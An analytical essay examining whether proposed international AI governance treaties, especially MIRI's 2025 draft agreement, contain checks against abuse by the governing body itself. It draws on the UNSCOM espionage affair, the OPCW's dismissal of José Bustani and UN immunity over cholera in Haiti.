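# Do Published Blueprints for International AI Governance Neglect Abuse by the Governing Body?

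## What would these governing bodies do, and what would count as abuse?

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have published draft treaties and agency designs for an international body that would have the power to stop, inspect or license the development of the most capable AI systems. No state has adopted any of these texts. Here, "blueprint" means any such published design, and "governing body" means the whole institution a blueprint would create, both the council of states that makes decisions and the technical staff that carries them out.

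Critics argue that the blueprints guard against states that cheat but do little to stop the governing body from abusing its powers. Defenders reply that safeguards strong enough to prevent such abuse could leave the body unable to enforce anything.

### Why some researchers want a halt

The strictest blueprints address the risk of superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that developers do not know how to control such a system and that building one soon would likely cause human extinction. They want a worldwide halt until the field can justify its confidence that work can safely resume, which could take decades.

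Others who share the worry propose less restrictive measures. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The same day Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed legislation to slow AI development but called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

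Governments are a long way from any of this. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The United States and China had by then discussed a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet working, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of what he calls superintelligence, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, which reports the remark, uses "SI" to mean AI in general.

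### Training, chips and verification

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training is the computation that adjusts them until the model performs well. Pre-training builds the model from large datasets, and post-training then modifies it. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Before a model is trained, nobody can confidently predict what it will be able to do, so regulators who want to act in advance need another way to estimate how dangerous it might be, and total FLOP is the usual candidate.

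In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published an example agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), called the "MIRI draft" from here on. It sets limits on AI training by the amount of compute used. Training below 10²² FLOP would need no permission, training between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and training above 10²⁴ would be illegal. Post-training of existing models would have a lower ceiling of 10²³. These limits are low by the standards of existing models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts about thirty models above 10²⁵ as of 2025.

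The thresholds would also have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the FLOP needed for a given capability to a third each year. If that continued, a developer could do with 10²⁴ FLOP in two years what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today, so a fixed threshold would allow more capable models every year. The body therefore needs the power to lower thresholds, and whoever holds that power can suddenly put a law-abiding laboratory in violation.

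Chips are the practical means of controlling AI training. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised AI chips, most of which Nvidia designs. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. The MIRI draft would monitor every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half of their peak speed in a low-precision number format, they perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. An unmonitored cluster of that size could therefore reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴.

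Verification means confirming that others keep the rules. Blueprints often model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, while AI capabilities have no such physical measure, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out. An AI inspectorate would have to look at code, data, chip workloads and the people who do the research. Much of this is secret for commercial or military reasons.

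### The powers on offer

Blueprints differ in how much power they would give a governing body. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines an agency that would develop safeguards, monitor compliance and spread access to the technology, with duties that could grow over time. The MIRI draft goes much further and is a useful illustration because it includes all the contested powers. Its governing body consists of an Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General.

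This body could set and change the limits. If delay posed a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the permitted size of unmonitored clusters and the boundaries of restricted research. The change would stand for thirty days before it needed the council's approval (Article III). A division of the technical body would sort restricted research into "controlled" and "banned" (Article VIII). Nobody in a member state could fund, teach or publish banned work. The restrictions would cover more efficient training methods for general-purpose models and better AI chips, but not research on applications such as medical diagnosis.

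Anyone planning a training run in the monitored band would first have to submit all of the code and data through their government. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would each have to approve the run in writing, and the technical body could pause it later if the model's behaviour looked worrying (Article IV). Monitored data centres would accept continuous verification (Article VII). Suspected secret sites would be subject to challenge inspections, and the host state would have 24 hours to grant access (Article X). Researchers with a background in restricted fields could face interviews and monitoring of their employment (Article IX). Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, which they consider few enough to track.

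The governing bodies would also have means of coercion. Owners would have to switch off chips whose use the technical body could not verify, and the verification methods may include hardware that lets the council disable chips remotely (Article VII). The council could order a violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions and recommend "Protective Actions" (Article XI). Member states would carry out these actions, which could go as far as sabotage by cyberattack and military strikes on AI facilities, and may target countries that never joined (Article XII).

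The reach of such powers depends partly on how superintelligence is defined, because a wider definition covers more ordinary work. Article II of the MIRI draft defines it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which sounds narrow, but the article also presumes that any unauthorised development beyond the training limits is aimed at superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's bill before the US Congress, uses a wider definition that includes systems able to match human performance across a broad range of tasks.

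### Abuse and noncompliance

Noncompliance means that a state, firm or person breaks the rules the body enforces; the standard example is hiding a data centre. Abuse means that the body's staff, its head or the states that control it use its powers outside or against their stated purpose. An honest mistake is neither, and a decision that serves that purpose is not abuse merely because it is harsh. A government that harasses a critic through its own national AI agency abuses national power, but this counts as abuse of the governing body's power only if the government uses the body's authority or files.

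Proponents of a halt treat the danger of abuse as real. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could misuse parts of their scheme, such as monitoring training runs and tracking researchers, for authoritarian ends. Barnett and Scher rated the risks of four possible futures on their own judgment. They gave an international halt a "Mid" risk of bad lock-in, meaning a world stuck in harmful conditions such as a stable global dictatorship, and rated its other risks "Low".

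Abuse can take four forms, and the examples that follow are invented.

Overreach occurs when the body's staff or its head uses a power for a purpose it was never meant to serve. Suppose a university group publishes a paper on errors in the body's inspections, and the head, embarrassed, has the group's field reclassified as banned research.

Capture is control of the body by one or a few members who use it for their own ends. Two dominant states might approve large medical models for their own companies and refuse the same exemption to a competitor from a third country, citing safety each time. The IAEA's experience suggests that good inspection alone does not prevent this. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* finds that the legitimacy of the agency's safeguards weakens once results enter politics dominated by the great powers. Companies can also capture the body, and *The Open-Weight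 Paradox* (2026) lists regulatory capture by industry among the risks that any AI governance institution would have to deal with.

Misuse of information involves material that the body obtained lawfully. For example, an inspector might review a company's training code before approving a run, memorise the unusual parts and describe them to a rival firm in the inspector's home country. This form of abuse is hard to notice because the inspection itself broke no rule.

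Outlived powers are powers that the body keeps or widens after the reason for them has gone. For example, researchers might solve the control problem to the satisfaction of nearly everyone in the field, and the body, whose budget depends on licensing, might extend its licences to office software instead of winding down. Growth alone doesn't prove abuse. IAEA safeguards at first covered only research reactors and small power reactors and are now extensive, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* presents that history as a point in the IAEA model's favour. The test is whether the stated purpose still requires the power. This test will be difficult to apply to a halt that may last decades, especially because Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions for lifting restrictions open to debate.

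### Eight checks

A check is a rule or organ that limits, reviews or ends the body's use of its powers. Eight checks together would cover the four forms of abuse.

1. A limited mandate. The text lists what the body may do and for what purpose, and it names the conditions under which the powers end. This answers overreach and outlived powers.
2. Separation of rule-making, inspection and judgment. An official who holds all three functions can move a line, find someone across it and convict them. Splitting the functions answers overreach, and it hinders capture because a member state must then win over several organs.
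3. Independent review. A court or panel whose members the council and the head cannot dismiss at will examines the body's decisions. Prior review must finish before the body may act. Later review follows an action already in force and can reverse it or award compensation. Either kind answers overreach and capture.
4. A right of complaint for persons and firms. A researcher or company can bring a case without the help of a government. This counts most under capture, when the complainant's government may be the culprit or afraid of the culprit, and it also gives the victims of overreach or a leak somewhere to go.
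5. Limits on emergency powers. The text defines an emergency, caps the life of each measure and states who must vote to renew it. This answers overreach by the head and outlived powers.
6. A workable way to remove the head. "Workable" means that one friendly state cannot block the removal. The check answers overreach at the top.
7. Outside audit, publication and whistleblowing against the body. Staff need a safe way to report their own institution, which is a different thing from a hotline for reporting states that cheat. This check bears on all four forms, since a court or a council can do little about conduct that nobody outside hears of.
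8. Limits on the use of information. The text restricts who may see inspection material and for what purpose, and attaches penalties to leaks. This answers misuse of information.

Of the four kinds of abuse, capture has the weakest safeguards. The states that control a body will usually also appoint its reviewers, vote on who leads it and pay its auditors, so these checks constrain those states only if someone else has a say in the appointments.

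Each draft is marked "yes," "in part," or "no" on each check, with the deciding clause listed beside the mark. If a check concerns states as well as persons and firms, a rule that protects only states is marked "in part." A firm commitment to write the rule later in an annex is also marked "in part." A hope that appears only in the commentary does not count, because commentary would not bind anyone.

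The marks are based on the blueprints' text, and a check that exists on paper may fail in practice. For example, a treaty can let a majority vote to remove the head, but that vote may never pass if most of the voters depend on a state that wants the head to stay.

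## Have comparable international bodies been abused?

No international body has held powers like those in the MIRI draft, so the evidence must come from institutions that held a few of them. American intelligence services gathered information through a UN weapons inspectorate in Iraq during the 1990s. In 2002 the United States pushed the head of the chemical weapons agency out of office. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, the victims could find no court or panel that would hear them. The Haiti case shows what recourse people have once an international body has harmed them, although the outbreak was not abuse in the sense used here, because nobody misused a power to cause it.

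### UNSCOM and American intelligence

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, in 1991 to verify that Iraq gave up its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles. Like a strict AI inspectorate, it searched for things its host was trying to hide and used video cameras to keep a permanent watch on more than 300 arms installations and research facilities. But it had little technology of its own and borrowed equipment and experts from governments, including the United States.

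From January 1996, UNSCOM and the United States jointly used commercial scanners to intercept the radio messages with which Iraqi units coordinated the hiding of weapons. This served UNSCOM's mandate, but the same units also protected Saddam Hussein. Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post on 6 January that Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, had become convinced that Washington had used the operation to penetrate Saddam's security apparatus. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's first chairman, had complained to the director of the CIA in September 1996 that his commission had carried out three collection missions but could not get the data. Lippman and Goshko (1999) reported in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* that American officials called the intelligence they received a by-product of the inspectors' work.

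A second operation, if the reporting is right, used UNSCOM's equipment for American military spying unrelated to weapons inspection. In March 1996 UNSCOM began sending its camera images to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. In another Post article on 2 March, Gellman (1999) reported that the American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas in the equipment. The antennas picked up microwave traffic between Iraqi commanders and their troops, which was valuable to American military planners but of no use to UNSCOM. The Americans told neither Ekeus nor his successor, Richard Butler. One official said Washington did not want its access to depend on a multinational body. Others said they had considered the risk of discrediting arms inspections but had gone ahead because discovery seemed unlikely.

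The evidence for the first operation is much better than for the second. Springer reports in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that the Clinton administration confirmed it had installed equipment to intercept the coded radio traffic of Iraq's security services. The only evidence for the hidden antennas comes from the unnamed officials and classified documents that Gellman cites. Ekeus did not believe the story, because Iraqi agents regularly took the relay stations apart and should have noticed anything odd. The State Department would neither confirm nor deny it. CBS News reports in *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* that a White House spokesman said everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM.

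UNSCOM answered to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Secretary-General Annan had no direct oversight of it, and when he asked Butler whether the first reports were true, Butler denied them. Exposure was left to the press. One of Annan's advisers told Gellman that Annan would rather see the news media report the matter than risk a direct dispute with the UN's most important member. By then it was too late to stop the operation, because the inspectors had left Iraq ahead of American and British air strikes in December 1998 and the Americans had already abandoned the hidden antennas.

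As a remedy, a UN panel proposed in March 1999 that UNSCOM employ its own inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments, and monitor only for the purposes the Security Council had set. Springer reports that the panel still wanted an inspection system that would be "if anything, more intrusive". The Council replaced UNSCOM with a new inspectorate that December.

The affair also helped Iraq by giving it a legitimate complaint against the inspectors, even though it had hidden weapons from them. Iraq had said for years that the inspectors were spies, and Washington had dismissed this as propaganda. The Arms Control Association wrote at the time that the reports of spying might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. Safeguards against misuse of information would therefore have helped the inspectors too, which counts against the claim that such safeguards only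 hinder enforcement.

### The dismissal of José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies that states comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its structure is close to that of the MIRI draft. A conference of all member states sits above an executive council of states and a technical staff led by a Director-General. José Bustani of Brazil became the first Director-General in May 1997. Three years later, the conference renewed his appointment by acclamation, a year early, for a term that would have lasted until May 2005.

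The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* describes what happened next. On 28 February 2002 the American representative asked Bustani to resign. He stayed, and on 21 March the United States put a no-confidence motion to the executive council. Seventeen members supported it, five opposed it and eighteen abstained, leaving it well short of the required two-thirds of all members. The United States then called for a special session of the conference, which dismissed him with immediate effect on 22 April, by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Slightly fewer than half of the states present voted for dismissal.

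The United States accused Bustani of poor financial management, a lack of transparency and destroying staff morale. Those complaints may have had some basis, since the OPCW told the judges that several members already had doubts about him in 2000 and renewed his term only because there was no other candidate. Bustani has long maintained that the United States really wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into the convention while it was preparing for war. He also told the judges that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. No independent body examined either side's account.

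The ILO Administrative Tribunal heard the case because the OPCW, like many international organisations, lets it settle disputes with employees. The OPCW argued that a Director-General was not an employee and that his dismissal was a political decision no court could review. The judges rejected both arguments. They held that ending an official's contract early is an administrative decision, even if the reasons are political and the organisation's highest organ takes it. They also waived the usual requirement of an internal appeal, because Bustani would have had to appeal to a council established under his own authority and then wait for his successor to make the final decision.

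In July 2003, fifteen months after the vote, the judges set aside Bustani's dismissal. They found that the conference had "felt bound" to act at the "insistent request" of the United States, and that its stated reasons were extremely vague. They reasoned that officials would be open to political pressure if members could dismiss an organisation's head at will. Grave misconduct might justify removal, they said, but only after a hearing before an independent and impartial body. They awarded Bustani his lost salary up to May 2005, €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. They did not order his reinstatement, which he had not requested, and they did not rule on his claim that the conference had misused its authority.

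It is therefore fair to call the episode "capture", though no court has done so. The United States could remove an OPCW head it disliked, as every later head would know, even though it lost the first vote and did not run the organization from day to day.

Later review by independent judges helped the dismissed Director-General but did almost nothing to protect the institution. His successor was already in office, and the OPCW had to pay the damages, so all its members bore the cost, not just the one that had demanded the dismissal. The tribunal also hears only employees' complaints, so a chemical company with a grievance against the OPCW could not have used it, and neither could an AI laboratory under a similar arrangement. Within those limits, the tribunal still has force. Kanth (2026) reported in February, in *ILO tribunal rules against WTO in ex-DDGs contract dispute*, that it had ordered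 the World Trade Organization to compensate two former deputy heads whose contracts the Director-General had ended.

Bustani's dismissal also complicates one of the eight checks, a workable way to remove the head. The Chemical Weapons Convention had no clause on dismissal, but the conference dismissed him anyway. The check requires that no single friendly state can block a removal, and none could have saved Bustani. But this also made it worthwhile for a powerful state to press the others to remove him. A removal clause needs stated grounds and a fair hearing as well as a majority that can act.

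### Cholera in Haiti

Peacekeepers from Nepal began arriving at a UN camp near the Haitian town of Mirebalais on 8 October 2010. They had trained in Kathmandu during a cholera outbreak. About a week later a contractor emptied the camp's waste tanks, found the septic pit full and dumped the waste where it ran into a stream that feeds the Artibonite River. Haiti had no record of cholera before that month. By May 2016 the UN had counted 9,145 deaths and 779,212 infections, according to *Extreme poverty and human rights* (Alston, 2016), a report to the General Assembly by the UN's independent expert on that subject. Screening and preventive treatment of the troops would have cost about $2,000, according to a study cited in *Violations of the Right to Effective Remedy*, a submission by the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic. The clinic wrote it with the victims' lawyers, so it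 is not a neutral source.

Section 2 of a 1946 convention gives the UN immunity from every form of legal process unless it expressly waives that immunity. In return, Section 29 requires the UN to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for private-law disputes, such as injury claims. The UN's agreement with Haiti promised a standing commission to settle such claims. The UN never set one up, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic.

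In November 2011 some 5,000 victims petitioned the UN for a hearing, compensation and an apology. The UN's chief lawyer took sixteen months to reply that the claims were "not receivable", because considering them would mean reviewing political and policy matters. She also refused mediation and a meeting. Her office, the Office of Legal Affairs, thus both defended the UN and decided that it had no case to answer. Alston finds the reasoning wholly unconvincing. The victims alleged negligence over waste and medical screening, which are ordinary grounds for an injury claim, and the UN often settles negligence claims after traffic accidents. If the need to look at an internal policy makes a claim political, hardly any claim against the UN could succeed. The legal opinion behind the refusal remained confidential. *Extracting Accountability*, an account of how UN human rights experts took up the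 case, reports that the Office of Legal Affairs also told officials not to discuss responsibility publicly.

The victims sued in New York and lost on appeal on 18 August 2016. Their main argument was that the UN's immunity depends on its duty under Section 29 to offer a settlement procedure, so the UN forfeits immunity if it offers none. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected this argument in *Georges v. United Nations* (2016). It held that Section 2, by naming express waiver as the only exception to immunity, rules out others. It also found no wording in the convention, such as "if" or "provided that", that makes immunity conditional on Section 29.

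The plaintiffs next argued that the UN had lost the treaty's benefits by breaking it. The court replied that private persons cannot raise a breach of a treaty between states unless a state protests, and none had. The United States had asked the court to dismiss the suit. The judges therefore never decided whether the UN had breached its duty to provide a settlement procedure. They also rejected the argument that immunity violated the constitutional right of access to the courts, because that reasoning would also undo the immunity of judges, prosecutors and legislators.

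Another group of victims argued that the UN had waived its immunity in reports from the 1990s that accepted "liability" for damage by peacekeepers. In *LaVenture v. United Nations* (2018), an order without precedential force, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled that the reports referred to liability before claims commissions and internal UN procedures, not before national courts, although no claims commission existed for Haiti.

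There is good reason for immunity, because without it a hostile national court could paralyse an international body. A court in a country that wanted to protect its own AI laboratories could do the same to an AI inspectorate. Alston accepts the principle but objects to immunity without any alternative remedy. He calculates that the claims would have cost almost $40 billion at the rates the plaintiffs sought, $100,000 for each death and $50,000 for each illness. That is nearly five times the yearly budget for all UN peacekeeping. But the General Assembly had already capped such payments and tied them to local standards, and the UN had settled earlier peacekeeping claims with lump sums.

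Public embarrassment made the UN act when the law had not. In August 2016 a draft of Alston's report leaked to the press and the UN promised a new approach. In December the Secretary-General apologised and launched a $400 million plan that relied on voluntary donations, but the UN continued to deny legal liability. The UN's trust fund for the cholera response had received $21.9 million by the end of 2025, none of it that year, and had 56 cents left, according to UNDP's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026). Some of the money went to community projects, but three years into the plan the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic found that victims still could not obtain individual compensation. The UN's member states gained from the refusal to accept liability, because they would otherwise have had to pay. Alston suspects that the UN could not have held its position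 without at least the acquiescence of the United States and other members of the Security Council.

### Weakness and overreach

The IAEA has inspected nuclear sites for about sixty years and the OPCW has inspected chemical sites since 1997, but nobody has proven that a member state used either body's routine inspections as cover for espionage on the scale Gellman described. Consent may partly explain this record. When reporters asked in 1999 whether the UNSCOM affair would harm other treaties, the State Department's spokesman replied that Iraq was a unique case because other arms control arrangements are voluntary. The MIRI draft is voluntary for its members, but its Protective Actions could reach states that never joined, and for those states it would resemble UNSCOM more than the IAEA. A clean record is also weaker evidence against secret abuse than against open abuse, since even UNSCOM's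 chairman says he knew nothing of the antennas.

Even with injury claims, the UN seems to refuse outright only rarely. Alston reports that a former official who dealt with claims from peacekeeping missions for ten years could name only one other case that the UN had turned away on the same grounds as Haiti's. That case concerned lead poisoning in UN-run camps in Kosovo, and an advisory panel that the UN had set up found the mission responsible in 2016. The UN settles many other claims but keeps the settlements confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how fair they are.

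Scholars disagree about whether the danger comes mainly from international organisations or from powerful states. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane argue in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005) that international organisations are more constrained than their critics suppose, because states supervise them and control their budgets, and that powerful states are harder to hold to account. Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore, in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), put more of the blame on the organisations, whose staff have their own authority and whose bureaucratic habits can lead them to follow rules at the expense of the rules' purpose. The Bustani affair fits Grant and Keohane's view. The UN lawyers' conduct over Haiti fits Barnett and Finnemore's, although powerful states were content with the result there too.

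Grant and Keohane also distinguish accountability to those who entrusted an institution with power from accountability to the people its actions affect. This distinction helps explain the Haitian case. The UN was accountable in the first sense throughout, since its member states could have ordered a settlement at any time, but the Haitian victims needed the second kind. An AI laboratory in a country outside the council would be in much the same position as those victims.

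International bodies can fail through weakness or through overreach, and in these cases the two went together. UNSCOM could not obtain the data from its own collection missions, the OPCW could not resist a major funder, and the UN could raise only a small part of the money it had promised. Each was weak towards powerful states, and in Iraq and The Hague this weakness allowed a powerful state to use the body for its own ends. Control over the budget is supposed to keep an organisation honest, but Bustani said the United States had used it against him. Giving member states more control would not have prevented any of this. A governing body with its own income and inspectors would be harder to capture, but also harder to restrain if its staff overreached.

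### Limits of the comparison

None of these bodies could switch off a country's computers or ban a field of research, and all of them depended on states for force. When Iraq shut out the inspectors after the December 1998 air strikes, UNSCOM could do nothing about it. The MIRI draft would still leave military action to member states, but if the council could disable chips remotely, it could stop a company's work without sending anyone. The UN's terrorist sanctions lists, which freeze the assets of named people, are a closer precedent for this kind of power, although states carry out the freezing.

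Information would also be easier to steal. American intelligence allegedly needed hidden antennas and a team of engineers to spy through UNSCOM, whereas an AI inspector could memorise training code during a review without any equipment. However, the MIRI draft would have American and Chinese inspectors work side by side, and each would have reason to watch the other, unlike the technicians who maintained UNSCOM's cameras. This rivalry would make it harder for either state to spy, but it would not protect a third country against both of them.

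These three cases show that misuse of information and pressure on a body's leadership are real risks, even in organisations with narrow mandates and respectable purposes. They cannot show how often such things happen, because they became known through something going wrong. Haiti is the loosest comparison, since the harm came from sewage rather than from any regulatory power. Its legal lesson would apply to an AI body only if the founding treaty granted a similar immunity and left the claims procedure to be settled later.

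## What checks does MIRI's 2025 draft agreement contain?

The MIRI draft neither grants its governing body immunity from lawsuits nor sets up a procedure for claims against it, so it leaves open whether victims could sue the body, the question on which the Haitian victims lost. Most of the checks it does contain let the United States and China restrain the body's staff and each other, and they do much less for anyone else.

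Scher and colleagues offer the text as an example, call its numbers best guesses and expect governments to negotiate the details. Some of the gaps may therefore exist only because the draft is unfinished. But the annexes it calls for deal with matters such as the definition of AI chips, monitoring methods and the destruction of hardware, and none would cover appeals, audits or removal from office.

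### Who decides

Article III gives the main decisions to the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. The council sets policy, adopts the budget, approves challenge inspections and appoints the Director-General, who runs the Coalition Technical Body for a four-year term that the council can renew once. All of the council's "proactive" decisions require consensus (III.3.c). The technical body can act without that consensus, but each council member can veto its decisions, so either country can stop almost anything.

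Countries outside the council can join the agreement but get no vote. The council may invite selected states to its discussions and show them sensitive information (III.3.d). Every member state sends a representative to the division that classifies research (VIII.5), and members can suggest amendments, which the council need not adopt (XIV.3). Only council members fund the regular budget (III.5), which spares poorer countries the expense but leaves two governments in control of the money. Grant and Keohane are confident that states can supervise international organisations partly because states control the organisations' funding.

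### The powers most open to abuse

The power to ban research would be the easiest to turn against critics. Article VIII restricts only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine verification of compliance, but the second ground is broad. The university group imagined earlier wrote a paper exposing errors in the body's inspections. A Director-General who wanted to suppress that paper could cite the second ground, because the paper arguably shows cheats how to escape detection.

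The Research Controls division sorts restricted work into controlled and banned. It also answers questions about where the boundary lies and, under Article IX, designs the methods for catching people who cross it. The Director-General can move that boundary in an emergency and can create and disband divisions, apparently including the one for legal and compliance matters.

The interviews and job monitoring in Article IX would cover people who now work in "adjacent areas" as well as those who once worked on restricted topics. American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, and both countries could also place auditors in high-risk organisations. Depending on what counts as adjacent, Article IX could affect many more people than the technical staff of the leading companies, since Scher and colleagues put attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000. A researcher's home state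 may oversee an interview to prevent misconduct, but this will not protect researchers from their own government. Article IX includes no right to decline an interview or to bring a lawyer.

The draft gives individual inspectors a lot of discretion over training runs. Either the American or the Chinese inspector may withhold approval of a monitored run or demand changes to it (IV.2.b), with no deadline and no duty to give reasons. The United States and China have some protection against each other, because a country whose inspector blocks the other's runs without good reason can expect the same in return. A South Korean laboratory lacks this protection because its government has no inspector who could retaliate.

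The governing body would also control the hardware. The technical body must approve each transfer of AI chips (V.6), and the council can cap their total annual production (VI.7). Where chips have a remote switch, the council could use it "if compliance cannot be verified" (VII.1.d). An owner could therefore lose the use of its chips without having broken any rule.

The United States and China each run their own verification effort, built on their intelligence services. Article X.4 requires the technical body to give both everything it receives or generates, and forbids it to "filter or withhold" anything. Neither country would need to spy through the inspectorate, as the Americans allegedly did through UNSCOM, because the agreement would entitle both to the inspectors' material.

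That duty conflicts with other protections in the draft. Article X.2 requires the technical body to conceal the identity of whistleblowers, and Article XIII denies states access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. The draft includes no rule on which provision prevails. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret data centre to the technical body, it could decide that her name is information it must share with Beijing.

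Member states do not need prior permission to use force. Under Article XII, any member state may undertake Protective Actions if it has "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or imminently intends to. The acting state judges the evidence itself, and the other members promise not to respond to a "measured" action with reprisals or sanctions.

### Marks on the eight checks

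| Check | Mark | Deciding clauses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited mandate | In part | Articles I and VIII.1 state a purpose, but XV.1 makes the agreement unlimited in duration |
| 2. Separation of functions | In part | Only the council can find a violation (XI.3), but it also sets policy and approves inspections (III.3.b) |
| 3. Independent review | No | The council reviews disputes and Protective Actions (XI.2, XII.9) |
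| 4. Complaints by persons and firms | No | Only member states can raise a concern (XI.1) |
| 5. Limits on emergency powers | In part | Emergency changes last thirty days (III.4.d), with no definition of "security risk" and no bar on repetition |
| 6. Workable removal of the head | No | The council can recall the head (III.4.b), but apparently only by consensus (III.3.c) |
| 7. Audit, publication and whistleblowing against the body | In part | States must publish a statement on each Protective Action (XII.6) |
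| 8. Limits on the use of information | In part | Inspectors have duties of confidentiality (IV.2, X.3.f), but the two powers receive everything (X.4) |

The veto is the strongest of the existing checks. If an order from the Director-General harms American or Chinese interests, the affected government can cancel it on its own. The rivalry between the two also makes it likely that at least one of them is paying attention. The veto is of little use to a third country if neither government cares about its problems.

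The limits on challenge inspections protect every member state. A country can face at most twenty a year (X.3.e) and must approve the inspectors, so the council could not harass it with constant inspections. The cap does not cover the continuous monitoring of declared data centres. The council must also approve each inspection by consensus, which apparently allows the United States or China to block an inspection of its own sites. This would protect the two powers but weaken enforcement against them.

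The draft's confidentiality rules are fairly specific. Technical staff may see training data only under supervision and with their access logged, and inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of a training facility. After a challenge inspection, inspectors may tell the council only what is pertinent to the agreement. But the draft sets no penalty for staff who leak, although Scher and colleagues note that IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks. Exposing a protected whistleblower does count as a violation, but the remedies for violations are aimed at states.

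The draft agreement gives generous protection to whistleblowers who report cheating. It covers employees, contractors, officials and their families, voids contracts that would silence them, and commits member states to offering asylum (X.2). It protects reports of planned, attempted or completed violations, and of anything else that could seriously endanger human survival. The clause's examples, such as concealed chips and falsified declarations, all involve cheating on the agreement. An employee of the technical body who discovers that a colleague is selling training code would have to argue that this is also a violation. She could report it to the technical body or to a member state, but the ban on retaliation binds only member states, so nothing in the text would stop the technical body from dismissing her.

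People and firms outside the body have even less recourse. A researcher can ask the Research Controls division to clarify or change the boundary of restricted research (VIII.5), but the division that drew the boundary also answers the request. Only a member state can raise a formal concern under Article XI. The concern can be about "the implementation of this Agreement", which might cover the technical body's conduct, but the procedure assumes that the respondent is another state, and the remedies in XI.3 apply only to states.

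The draft also does not provide for a court. Scher and colleagues based Article XI partly on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which encourages states to take suitable disputes to the International Court of Justice. They mention that provision in their commentary but did not include it in Article XI.

The agreement states the mandate's purpose but not when the mandate would end. Scher and colleagues discuss conditions for lifting the restrictions only in the accompanying paper. These include a years-long record of solving alignment problems. The agreement provides for a review conference every three years, which all member states can attend, but the conference has no power to change or end anything.

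The two council members can also amend any of these checks. They must send a proposed amendment to all member states with an explanation, but it takes effect once the council reaches consensus (XIV.4). In their commentary, Scher and colleagues describe such revisions as needing "substantial support from the parties", which is much more than the clause requires. They also warn that overzealous actors could impose misguided restrictions, so they evidently considered overreach, but they relied on the council to prevent it.

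A country that objects to an amendment can leave, but it must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips (XV.3). It remains exposed to Protective Actions after it leaves. Without these terms, a state could join, build up its chip industry and then withdraw to develop superintelligence. But the terms also mean that members could not discipline the governing body by threatening to leave, as they can with most international organisations.

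### A sudden cut in the training limit

The Director-General could have good reason to lower the ceiling on training from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP overnight. At the rate of algorithmic progress cited earlier, a tenfold cut offsets about two years of improvement. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2. After another discovery like that, a body that had to wait for a long debate might act too late.

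But suppose the evidence for the cut is thin, and the order takes effect while a South Korean laboratory is in the middle of a run that both inspectors had approved. The run requires 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which takes about 29 days on the laboratory's 200 H100 chips at the speed assumed earlier, 10¹⁵ operations a second for each chip. It is now five times the new limit. Article IV.2.g requires a government that discovers a run above the thresholds to halt it until the technical body approves it, and the draft has no exception for runs already under way. A thirty-day halt would roughly double the time the run takes.

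Under Article II, a run continued without approval would be presumed to be aimed at superintelligence, and Article XII requires evidence of such an aim for a Protective Action. The Director-General could therefore, by changing a number, supply part of the legal case for using force against a laboratory that was within the rules the day before.

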